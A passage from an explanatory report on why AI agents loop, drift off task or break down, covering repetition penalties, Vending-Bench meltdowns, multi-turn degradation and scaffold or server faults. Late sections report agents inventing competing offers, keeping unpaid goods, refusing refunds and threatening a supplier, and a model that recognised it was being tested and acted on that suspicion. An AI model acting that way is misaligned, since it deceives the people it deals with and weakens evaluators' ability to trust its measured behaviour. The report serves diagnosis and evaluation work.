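| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Reasoning models repeat sentences more than the instruction-trained models, and a high temperature removes most of these loops. At default settings with reasoning turned on, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, repeated sentences in only 0.3% of responses.

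Duan and colleagues conclude that looping is not significantly related to model size, which seems to contradict *Wait, Wait, Wait*. Their conclusion covers loops of digits and sentences together, across many model families. In both reasoning families in the table, the larger model loops sentences less often at every temperature.

Their figures for loops of digits are less reliable. They count any repeated run of digits longer than 500 tokens as a loop because, they say, no problem requires more than 500 digits. But one of their sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. That root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer ends in 700 zeros and could count as a loop.

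Loops of sentences tend to start when a model is stuck but keeps trying. Duan and colleagues found that words such as "Wait" and "But" became more frequent just before the repetition. The sentences also repeated in meaning before they repeated in wording, and this change was visible in the network's internal activity too. A loop that looks abrupt in a transcript may therefore have been building for many sentences.

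A higher temperature makes it easier for a model to leave a loop but does not correct what the model failed to learn. In the path-finding task, Pipis and colleagues found that the network averaged 67 steps at temperature 1, while a perfect learner would need 25.

### What repetition penalties miss

Developers often try to prevent loops with repetition penalties, which lower the scores of tokens that the model has already used. Chen and Wang show that a fixed penalty only raises the level at which a loop locks, because the model's preference for the loop can outgrow the penalty. In ten of their eleven models, a common fixed penalty left 77% to 100% of the phrases locked. A penalty that grew each time a token appeared left none locked at the end of the test when it counted tokens over the whole text. When it counted only the last 64 tokens, 56% to 99% of the phrases stayed locked in the same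 ten models.

Growing penalties can harm normal writing, which also reuses words. One such penalty cut the share of requested items that Llama-3.1-8B produced in structured texts from 66% to 43%.

A popular alternative called DRY penalises a token only if it would extend a passage copied from earlier text. If the copied passage already has m tokens, and m is at least 2, the next token's score falls by

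0.8 × 1.75^(m − 2)

DRY's penalty grows quickly as the copy gets longer, but to protect formatting, DRY resets its count after every line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. These characters are common in structured data, including the format many agents use for tool calls. If a loop never has more than six tokens between resets, the penalty cannot exceed 4.3, however long the loop runs. In Chen and Wang's tests, 61% of phrases with six tokens between resets stayed locked under DRY, compared with 0.2% of phrases with eight. When six models wrote freely, all 199 loops that appeared under DRY had seven tokens or fewer between resets.

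Chen and Wang closed this gap by also counting how many times the same continuation had followed the same text, whatever characters it contained. Adding this count to DRY cut looping outputs from 167 to 34 in 1,800 structured texts, and none of the 34 reached the length limit.

An evaluator who turns on a penalty such as DRY to avoid loops may end up measuring a weaker version of the model. DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points because correct solutions often reuse expressions. It also cut the success rate from above 90% to about 10% when users asked for the same text several times. Chen and Wang avoided the loss in mathematics by replacing DRY's own penalty with their count.

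### Removing repeats from the stored attention data

Penalties adjust the scores after the network has computed them. Another approach changes which earlier tokens the network can attend to. Duan and colleagues found that their models attended mainly to the most recent tokens and to attention sinks, tokens at the start of the input that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content. Once a loop fills the recent text, the model attends to little besides the loop and the sinks.

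*LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by intervening in the key-value cache, where the software that runs a model stores attention data for earlier tokens to save computation. Some systems save memory by keeping only the tokens that have received the most attention, which in a loop are the repeated ones. The method detects loops by checking for low variety in the output, high confidence and repeated endings. It then deletes the repeats from the cache but keeps the first 32 tokens, some of the recent text that was not part of the loop, and a thin sample of the older text.

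On prompts designed to cause loops, two small models looped in 93.5% to 100% of runs without LoopGuard and in 1.3% to 2.7% with it. Constantly deleting parts of the cache, without waiting for a loop, still left 80% of runs looping. The results support the idea that recent repetitions keep a loop going, at least in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

LoopGuard intervened about five times per run on average, so the low figures don't mean that the model recovered after one intervention. Xu and colleagues counted a run as a loop only if it came within 20 tokens of the 2,500-token limit, so a run that looped for a while and then stopped would not count. They measured variety and length on these prompts, so a varied passage about something else would have scored as well as a return to the task.

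### What follows when a loop breaks

The most detailed examples are two responses by OpenThinker3-1.5B in *Wait, Wait, Wait*. The model never left the problem in either one. In the first, it had to count certain eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, and went through the same reasoning several more times. Then it changed one of its equations, which ended the loop, and began working through the possible last digits. It got stuck again on the first of these, listing the same few sums until it ran out of tokens. In the second response, it went from one loop to the next while trying to solve a puzzle about pairs of letters.

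Pipis and colleagues also gave the unfinished response about eight-digit numbers to the stronger QwQ-32B. The model found the mistake in all five attempts when it took over at the first contradiction, but all of its attempts at temperature 0 looped when it took over at the final loop. Context contamination is a likely reason, since by then the text contained several rounds of the same failed reasoning.

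Preventing one loop can also lead to another. In four of Chen and Wang's experiments, DRY removed every loop with eight or more tokens between the special characters, but the number with five or fewer rose from 70 to 83.

A new instruction sometimes gets a model out of a loop. Duan and colleagues inserted text such as "Conclude now and provide the answer" into loops of digits. Depending on the model, 58% to 80% of the runs then finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens. This doesn't show that the answers were correct or even relevant.

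Yona and colleagues showed why a model moves from repetition to unrelated text when its input repeats a single token. The network processes the repeats as if they were the first token, which is usually the attention sink. Researchers have also found that text produced after long repetition can include passages memorised from the training data.

The same thing may happen when an agent repeats a whole sentence, but this is conjecture. A repeated sentence contains many different tokens, so the network should still be able to distinguish them from the first token. The single-token explanation fits Chroma's strange outputs, such as the one about the beach, much better than it fits a farewell after 20 repeated sentences.

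A model could also move from a loop to unrelated text by chance. When the next repeated token is nearly certain, all other tokens share the small remaining probability. If that probability is spread over thousands of poor candidates, the model may sample one unrelated to the task and continue from there. Chen and Wang measured how small the remaining probability becomes, but did not study what models write after sampling from it.

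An evaluator who finds a strange passage after a loop can therefore start by checking what was repeated. If the model repeated one token hundreds or thousands of times, as in a long row of hyphens, the attention-sink explanation is plausible. If it repeated a sentence a few dozen times, it makes more sense to look for an unlucky sampling draw or a new message from the scaffold.

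## How does an agent's own record lead it off task?

An agent's record can lead it off task when a mistake enters the history and the agent keeps working from it. Each later message may follow sensibly from the previous one, yet the agent ends up responding to a situation that does not exist. For example, the vending agent that reported its daily fee to the FBI had started by misreading a delivery date. That run is from early 2025, and the best current models manage a harder version of the same business for a simulated year without visible decline.

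### How a mistake becomes a fact

This kind of context contamination usually starts with a false statement, such as "the order has arrived". Researchers often call it a false belief, which here means only that the agent writes later messages as if the statement were true. The statement becomes part of the model's input at the next step, just like a genuine tool result. The agent then draws conclusions from it, such as that something must be broken because the goods have arrived but the machine is still empty. After enough of these conclusions, most of the history describes a broken system, and an emergency email becomes a likely continuation.

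Repetition can make a weak guess look well supported. Suppose the evidence favours a late delivery over a dishonest supplier by four to one, but the agent writes that the supplier may have cheated. If each mention of cheating doubled the odds that it happened, five mentions would make it eight times as likely as lateness, with no new evidence. A language model does not carry out this calculation, but it has no built-in rule for discounting claims it wrote itself.

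Independent mistakes also add up over a long run, but in contamination the first mistake raises the chance of the next.

### A business that closed with $476 left

Backlund and Petersson, who founded the evaluation company Andon Labs, published Vending-Bench in February 2025. The agent runs a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. It finds wholesalers online, orders by email, and tells a sub-agent to fill the machine and collect the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies. Each tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours.

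Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. The agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of history, but it could save notes in three kinds of database. A run ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for 10 consecutive days.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing with an average net worth of $2,218. A person who played once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's results varied widely, and its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days.

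| Message | What the agent did | The actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Before 190 | Told the sub-agent to stock goods that it assumed had arrived | The goods were still on their way |
| 190–193 | Searched for emergency contacts and wrote to an "Executive Team" about a critical system failure | The system worked, and the support team it was looking for did not exist |
| 245 | Gave notice that the business was closing | The business could have carried on |
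| 311 | Complained of unauthorised charges after the closure | The business was still open and owed its usual $2 a day |
| 359 | Reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime | They were the same daily fees |
| 391 | Answered a continue prompt by saying that the business was dead | It had $476, enough for 238 days of fees |

The original mistake was small, and waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. A supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, although the goods could arrive later in the day. The sub-agent correctly reported that the items were not there.

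A second false statement made the delay look urgent. The agent wrote that the business would fail after 10 days without sales, when the rule was actually about 10 days of unpaid fees. It then announced a closure that had no effect in the simulation. From that point, the agent's own emails described the business as no longer existing, so an ordinary fee looked like theft. Its report to the FBI follows fairly logically from this record, though it was absurd given the real situation.

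The shift was therefore gradual, at least up to the closure. The odder messages came later, in reply to prompts to continue that contained no new information. In message 411 the agent imitated an entry in a federal crime database, and in message 430 it wrote that the laws of physics rule out the business. Message 471 was a stage direction describing complete silence. The scaffold kept prompting until message 1,075, and the last reply was empty.

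The transcript makes contamination a very plausible cause but does not prove it. Testing this directly would mean correcting the false statement about the delivery, restarting the run from there many times, and comparing the results with restarts from the uncorrected history. Backlund and Petersson do not report such a test. The closest evidence comes from the mathematics problem that Pipis and colleagues handed to a stronger model. That model recovered from the first contradiction, but at temperature 0 it did not recover from the final loop.

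### The same mistake in other models

Most of the failures that Backlund and Petersson describe began with the same misunderstanding about deliveries, but the models then failed in different ways. In its worst run, o3-mini spent a long time looking for someone to fix the problem. Then, for about 1,300 messages, it wrote that it was using a tool but did not make the call in the required format. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

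Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, threatening legal action with notice that shrank from 30 days to one second. The disputed order cost $272.50, but the agent's claim grew to $30,926.50 and later to $54,520.50. Each demand apparently built on the previous ones, and the agent never checked again whether the goods had come.

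Because so many runs failed at the same point, they are weak evidence of how often these models would break down on other tasks. A clearer delivery email might have prevented many of the failures. The daily fee does not seem to be the main problem. When Backlund and Petersson removed it for GPT-4o mini, sales did not rise, and the agent got stuck waiting for the next day.

Some runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. At message 970 it was still requesting tasks, and offered to search for cat videos or write a screenplay about a vending machine. It then began to narrate its own actions in the third person. In the story, the agent checked its inbox, and at message 1,081 it found that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine, which explained the original error. It told the sub-agent to try again, and the business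 made some sales.

The agent found the useful fact in an email it had already seen. It recovered after more than 800 messages of unhelpful output, so an evaluator who stops a run at the first farewell may miss a later return to work. But recoveries were rare, and we can't tell from one example whether the storytelling helped the agent make the discovery or merely came before it.

### Does breakdown follow a full memory?

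If growing input caused these failures, they should have happened while the 30,000-token window was still filling. Backlund and Petersson compared the average day the window filled with the average day sales stopped.

| Model | Days until memory was full | Days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
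| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input cannot be the only explanation.

The correlation rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. That model's average and minimum results are identical, which suggests that its row may come from a single run. Even a correlation of 0.81 wouldn't show that a full memory causes failure. An agent that uses more messages per simulated day fills its memory in fewer days and also gets through fewer days before the message limit. That alone could make the two columns rise and fall together.

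On average, Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context window filled, while Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window filled. This is strong evidence against the idea that agents break down because their input is still growing.

Other memory problems remain possible. Once the context window is full, the scaffold drops the oldest messages, and the agent may lose a supplier's address or the evidence against a false belief. Poor summaries can cause similar losses. The window's length may also matter without triggering the breakdown. GPT-4o mini did worse with larger windows when Backlund and Petersson compared 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The day sales stop only roughly marks the breakdown, since the decisive mistake may have come much earlier.

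### Wrong answers in short conversations

A study of much shorter exchanges gives better evidence that a model's own earlier messages can mislead it. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) started with about 600 ordinary tasks, such as writing a function or solving a word problem. They gave 15 models from 2024 and 2025 either the whole instruction at once or one piece of it per turn. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user and chose which piece to reveal next. In one problem, the user first asks how much profit a friend made on a house, then reveals the purchase price, the repair costs and the rise in value.

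Across more than 200,000 conversations, models performed 39% worse on average when they received the information in pieces. Models that received all the pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces was not the main reason for the drop. The drop also did not require long inputs, since every conversation stayed below 20,000 tokens and most were under 8,000.

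The models became much less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran each task 10 times per model and setting. They call the 90th-percentile score "aptitude" and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles "unreliability". Aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. For the same instruction, a good run and a bad run were typically about 50 points apart on a 100-point scale.

The models often answered before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on those answers in later turns. In one variation, the user ended the conversation by saying that the earlier answers were wrong and restating every requirement. The models improved but still did worse than models given the same requirements in a fresh conversation, apparently because the earlier exchange, including the wrong answers, was still affecting them. Laban and colleagues therefore advise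 users to start a new conversation with all their requirements in one message.

Even at a temperature of 0, unreliability stayed at about 30 points in the conversations that revealed information gradually, because small early differences grew over later turns.

These results show how an early assumption can damage later work, but not how often it leads to a farewell or an invented crisis. The study sorted replies into seven types, including answers, refusals and requests for clarification, but had no separate type for unrelated text.

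### In-context locking

In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the term "in-context locking" for agents that hold on to early assumptions or habits and stop exploring alternatives. Their agents had to discover hidden rules by experiment. In one environment, the agents moved around a grid to find out how each of five letters affected their score or energy. Runs averaged more than 60 tool calls in the standard setting and more than 400 in the longest.

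As evidence of locking, Luo and colleagues measured token entropy, which describes how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p_i × log₂(p_i)

Entropy is 2 bits when four possible tokens are equally likely, and about 0.24 bits when one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. For GLM-4.5, the only model in this analysis, median entropy fell as runs progressed in all three environments, then rose near the end. Luo and colleagues attribute the rise to the model writing its final answer, when uncertainty is often higher.

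Falling entropy is compatible with locking but does not establish it. A model also becomes more certain when it has found the right rule, or when it writes tool calls in a format it has used 50 times. Comparing entropy in successful and failed runs would help separate these explanations. Low entropy also makes sudden changes of subject less likely, so locking better explains why an agent clings to a wrong theory than why it abruptly says goodbye.

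An experiment that changed the agent's history provides more direct support. When the context was nearly full, Luo and colleagues cleared everything except the system message and told the agent to reread its own notes. This worked better than letting the run continue as usual. Removing old assumptions may have helped, but the reset also shortened the input, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Notes can also carry a false belief across the reset, since an agent that has written "the supplier is a fraud" will read it again afterward.

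### What counts of failures miss

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to count the causes of failure across many kinds of task. They collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, of which 1,995 failed, and used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories: environment, instructions, planning, false assumptions, forgetting, memory limits and history error accumulation. The last category is the closest to contamination by an agent's own record.

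| Setting | Runs | Failures | Planning errors | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 2,146 | 1,282 | 36.7% | Instructions 25.9%, environment 17.3%, memory limits 15.1% |
| Web | 767 | 582 | 74.9% | Environment 11.3%, memory limits 6.2% |
| Robot arms | 135 | 78 | 94.9% | All others together 5.1% |
| Database | 84 | 53 | 79.3% | Includes false assumptions, 7.5% |

History error accumulation accounts for 0.1% of the operating-system failures, or about one run, and none of the others. Contamination could still be common, because in their worked examples Wang and colleagues label each failure by its immediate cause at the turning point. By that rule, the vending agent that misread a delivery date might count as a false assumption, even if many later messages built on the mistake. The robot agents also wrote their whole plan in one message before acting, so they had no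 record of earlier actions that could mislead them.

The percentages are also approximate. The breakdown by setting implies that about 51% of all failures were planning errors, while the breakdown by model implies 57%. Wang and colleagues compared the automatic labels with a person's labels for only 40 failed runs.

None of the seven categories covers off-task output, but some example transcripts seem to contain it. In one, an agent has to count how often the word "error" appears in some log files. It finds eight lines in its results where it expected seven, looks at the file, and then suddenly counts the files in /etc, a system folder. Wang and colleagues treat this as a gradual drift away from the goal. Two other agents also switch to counting files in /etc and submit that number as their answer.

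Three agents are unlikely to have chosen the same irrelevant command by chance. Wang and colleagues made their operating-system tasks longer by adding steps to existing ones, and another of their examples asks about files in /etc. The agents may have skipped the added steps and gone straight to the original question. If so, they made a planning error by following part of the instruction too early, rather than changing the subject. Reading the full instruction would settle whether this happened.

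### How current models compare

The breakdown rates from 2025 do not apply to current models. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has replaced the original test and runs for a simulated year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. In the new test, suppliers may cheat or go out of business, deliveries can be late, and customers demand refunds. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders, so some of the improvement since 2025 could come from the scaffold.

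In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the ranking with an average final balance of $15,515, and the tenth-placed model averaged $7,343. According to Andon Labs, the top models tend to use tools at a steady rate all year with "no signs of performance degradation". In the original test, every model, on average, stopped selling before the run ended. The ranking reports average balances but not how many runs broke down, so a model could have an occasional meltdown and still rank well.

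A low balance is not evidence of a meltdown either, because a model can be coherent and still choose poor suppliers or bargain badly. In a 2026 talk about the benchmark that Backlund and Petersson created, Petersson said that Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7, and he connected this to Anthropic's decision to remove training meant to develop business skills. Even the leading models earn far less than the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could make in a year, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited by Epoch AI.

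Andon Labs now mostly highlights a different problem, dishonesty that serves the agent's goal of making money. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes agents that invent competing offers, keep goods they have not paid for and refuse refunds. The company also says that models "misremember prices all the time", but it counts a false price as a lie only if the correct one was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. False statements therefore still enter the records of current agents, but in the top models they no longer seem to stop the business from running.

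A true belief can also distort an agent's reading of events, as happened with Claude Fable 5.2. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper. It suspected that supplier failures and customer complaints were set-ups, placed only small orders and finished 12th. Its suspicion was partly right, since the simulation includes such events by design. The model kept running the business, so this was not a breakdown, but the suspicion may have affected its decisions.

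Anthropic said in June 2026 that an earlier version, Claude Fable 5, "stays focused across millions of tokens" and improves its work by using its own notes. In the card game Slay the Spire, access to saved files helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8. An agent's record can therefore help it considerably when the record is accurate.

Results from real businesses are too recent and cover too short a period to show much about coherence. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents develop their own business ideas and try to make a profit from real customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, and all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with no sales and an average loss of $89, largely because it spent so little. Many new businesses would lose money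 in their first 77 hours, even with a perfectly coherent manager.

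## When is the surrounding software to blame?

A model that is working normally can appear to leave its task because the surrounding software garbles or drops text before the model reads it, or picks the wrong tokens after the model scores them. The transcript may look the same as if the model had failed. But software faults often leave other evidence, such as problems that begin on the same date in many sessions, are linked to one type of server, or appear suddenly just after compaction.

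### Prompt formatting

Before each turn, the scaffold combines the history into one text using a chat template, which marks where each message begins and who wrote it. If the template labels a tool result as a user's message, the model may treat its contents as a request.

The template can also remove text. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to work in a Linux terminal. The scaffold sent each tool result as a user message, and templates of the kind the paper describes delete any reasoning written before the latest user message. Each new result could therefore erase the reasoning that led to it. A continue prompt would have the same effect.

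Many formatting differences are harmless. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's 2025 investigation of complaints about its coding agent, Codex. The team found two extra line breaks around the description of the agent's tools and concluded that they did not affect performance.

Wrong instructions can do far more damage. Gizmodo reports that, according to xAI, a software change on the night of 7 July 2025 added instructions telling its chatbot, Grok, to imitate the tone of users on X. Grok began echoing hate speech and praising Hitler. The sudden start pointed to the software, although a person who read only the replies could have blamed the model's training entirely. Training was partly to blame, since a better-trained model might have refused.

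A formatting fault normally affects every session that uses the same template. The fault is visible in the exact text sent to the model, but a transcript viewer that shows messages separately may hide that text.

### Missing history

Truncation removes part of the history without replacing it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes a case in the company's coding tool. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the tool was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug made it delete that reasoning again at every later turn. The model still had its earlier edits and tool calls but not its reasons for them. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

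The bug showed up as a change in a session that had worked well until it sat idle for an hour. Anthropic believes the bug also made some users reach their usage limits sooner, because the altered history no longer matched the copy its servers had stored for reuse. An evaluator could trigger a fault like this by pausing a test overnight.

The bug got through code reviews and automated tests. Anthropic's staff and evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, partly because an unrelated change to how the tool displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

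InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. A bug that caused reasoning to go missing could explain this, but so could a changed setting, because Anthropic had lowered the tool's default reasoning effort on 4 March. Even with a sample this large, telling the two apart required the software's history as well as the transcripts.

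### A failed summary in T1

Compaction can fail in a similar way. In one of Yang and colleagues' training campaigns, the requested summary length did not match the space available in the context, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The software then kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated work they had already finished, the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more task attempts ran out of time.

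Repeating the work was reasonable given what the agents could see. If an agent has repaired a program but its input contains only the original instruction and a few recent lines, it has good reason to start again. A person reading the full transcript sees the first repair and may conclude the agent is stuck in a loop.

Counting turns would not have corrected that impression. In the campaign that produced the final model, average turns doubled from about 10 to 21 while test scores rose, so the extra turns were probably useful. In another experiment, a reward rule meant to limit length pushed the average past 50. Yang and colleagues therefore call growth in turns "an ambiguous diagnostic". They warn that penalising long attempts would have left the memory failure in place.

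The campaign kept running and producing rewards, so no crash alerted anyone. The log of summary attempts was much more informative than the agents' behaviour because it showed that nearly every attempt had failed. The log does not prove that lost history caused all eight extra turns, since training was changing the model at the same time.

The typical sign of a compaction fault is a sudden change in behavior just after a summary, especially if the agent repeats earlier work. But a summary can harm the work even when the software runs as designed. Tibo reports that Codex did worse as the number of compactions in a session rose, and that the team changed the software to avoid summarizing summaries. An evaluator therefore has to read the summary to see what it left out.

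### Continue prompts and tool results

The scaffold must recognise a tool call to run it. If it misses a valid call, it sends a continue prompt, and the model may repeat the call or stop using tools. This failure appears in the log as a correctly written call with no result after it. In o3-mini's worst Vending-Bench run, by contrast, the model never wrote the calls correctly, so the error was the model's.

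A scaffold can also fail to register a submitted answer. The model has already submitted its answer, so a goodbye is a sensible reply to a prompt to continue. In that case, the transcript will show a submission shortly before the first goodbye. Prompts to continue can also clutter the context even when nothing has gone wrong.

Faulty tool results can mislead a model just as its own mistakes can. If a tool returns an empty file instead of a full one, the model may try to recover data that was never lost. The faulty result is itself evidence of the cause, and the same tool should cause similar problems in other sessions.

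Some cases involve both the model and the software. Tibo describes Codex agents that failed to apply an edit to a file, then deleted the file and recreated it. This usually works, but if something interrupts the agent after the deletion, the transcript ends with the agent deleting a file it was supposed to improve. The Codex team planned to limit such sequences in the software and train future models to avoid them.

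### Sampling code

A fault in the sampling code can produce a strange word even if the model's scores are correct. Codex uses constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. According to Tibo, a bug in this code produced token sequences unlike those in the model's training data, and some answers switched languages partway through. Fewer than 0.25% of sessions had the problem.

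In the published example, an English explanation of some code ends with a sentence in Korean. That sentence explains how to change the same code, so it is still on-task. An evaluator who could not read Korean might record it as unrelated text.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes another sampling fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely next tokens. The method was supposed to miss only unlikely tokens, if any, but it sometimes dropped the most likely one.

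Suppose three candidate words have probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%. If the software drops the first and rescales the others, the second word's probability rises from 2% to 67% and the third's from 1% to 33%.

This fault was hard to distinguish from bad luck. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on which operations had run earlier or whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. A normal answer when an evaluator reran the prompt would not have ruled out a software fault.

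### The servers running the model

The best-known server fault occurred in February 2024, when OpenAI's ChatGPT began writing nonsense. *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2024) explains that an update caused some configurations of OpenAI's graphics chips to compute wrong results, so the software selected slightly wrong token numbers. OpenAI identified the issue seven minutes after it announced an investigation, and ChatGPT was working normally about seven and a half hours later. A fault in the service was the natural explanation because a large number of users saw obvious gibberish at the same time.

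Anthropic had a much harder case in August and September 2025, when three faults overlapped. One was the sampling fault described above.

| Fault | Period | Models and share of traffic | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for a context window of 1 million tokens | From 5 August; main fix on 4 September | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% at the peak on 31 August | Worse answers |
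| Wrong settings on servers with Google's TPU chips | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 throughout | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and syntax errors in code |
| Sampling code dropped the likeliest token | From 25–26 August; reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | Unlikely words |

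The first fault was especially misleading in long sessions because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request went to the wrong server, later ones tended to go there too. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a session of 200 requests would have had an 80% chance of at least one misrouted request. With perfectly sticky routing, about 0.8% of sessions would have had every request misrouted. An evaluator who saw one session go wrong from start to finish while the others looked fine could easily mistake the fault for a lasting state of the model.

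About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock, but stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A fault whose rate varies with the provider or hardware in this way is unlikely to come from the model's weights. Tibo's team found a weaker pattern of the same kind, with slightly worse results on some older hardware, and then removed that hardware.

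Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company opened an investigation in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began on 5 August. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, in part because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. On 29 August, a routine change to how servers shared traffic sharply increased the misrouting, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the change with the new complaints. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the faults produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates". Anyone who tested Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's own service that August may have unknowingly included affected sessions in their results.

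Server faults can also produce empty replies. OpenAI (2024) reports that a bug caused ChatGPT to return empty replies during an outage of about two and a half hours on 17 June 2024. An automated test may count an empty reply as a failure to attempt the task.

The cause of some incidents remains unknown. *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes Grok answering a request for a PDF with several paragraphs of word salad in August 2026. The problem seemed limited to Grok's website, and the chatbot's account on X still worked. Starting a new session often helped, but not always. This pattern suggests a fault in the service, but xAI did not answer TechCrunch's questions, and its status page showed no incident. The Grok account called the problem a "rare temporary generation glitch", as Gizmodo also reports. The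 account's explanation is weak evidence, because a chatbot normally cannot inspect the servers it runs on.

### Mix-ups between sessions

Evaluators often run hundreds of sessions at once, and a fault in shared software can deliver one session's text to another. In March 2023, a similar bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. A cancelled request could leave its data on a shared connection, and an unrelated request could then receive it. The bug affected what users saw rather than what the model read, but a tool server that shares connections could misdeliver an agent's results in the same way.

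The best evidence of a fault in the surrounding software is the same passage in another session's log at about the same time. If an agent that should be repairing a program suddenly answers an exam question, an evaluator can search the other transcripts for that question. If none of them contain it, the model may have reproduced something from its training data.

### When the traces mislead

Off-task outputs that affect many sessions and have a clear start date can come from the model's training rather than the surrounding software. OpenAI, for example, traced a model's odd habit of mentioning goblins to the rewards used in its training. A habit like that can appear in many sessions as soon as a new model is released, much like a server fault. Running the model on other servers should help distinguish the two, because only a trained habit should persist.

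In a small evaluation, by contrast, a real software fault may affect only one session. Tibo gives 0.25% as an upper limit for the rate of the language-switching bug. At that rate, a test of 40 sessions would have about a 10% chance of containing even one case. If one did occur, the evaluator would probably see a single strange message, with no similar ones to suggest that the software had caused it.

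## What does a topic shift reveal about the model's internal state?

A topic shift on its own reveals little about a model's internal state, because many conditions inside the network could produce the same strange sentence. Researchers can learn some things from the network's internal activity, such as whether the model is in a repetition loop or how far it has moved from its usual assistant character. But they have studied chatbot conversations, planted instructions and mathematics problems, not agents that suddenly say goodbye during a long test.

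### What "state" can mean

A model's "internal state" may mean the text in its context, the activations the network computes from that text, or a lasting aim or feeling. Claims about each need different evidence.

The input text is the easiest thing to examine, because an evaluator can change part of it and run the model again. If the model returns to work after the evaluator deletes ten earlier farewells from the history, those farewells were keeping the behaviour going.

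Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network produces as it processes the text. They can show how the network has processed a passage, which the words alone may not, but they are not a separate memory that builds up during a session. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about that property. To find out whether that information affects the output, researchers have to change the activations and see what the model writes.

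A lasting aim should affect more than one message. If an agent aimed to stop working, it should tend to quit whenever it had the option, across differently worded tasks and even if that somewhat lowered its score. Feelings are harder to establish, since people might disagree about whether a model experiences anything even if they had a full account of its behaviour and activations.

### The Assistant Axis

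Developers train chat models to behave like a helpful assistant, but the same models can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and looked for a direction in each network's activations that separates the assistant from the other characters.

1. They listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each.
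2. The model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It also answered them in its default character.
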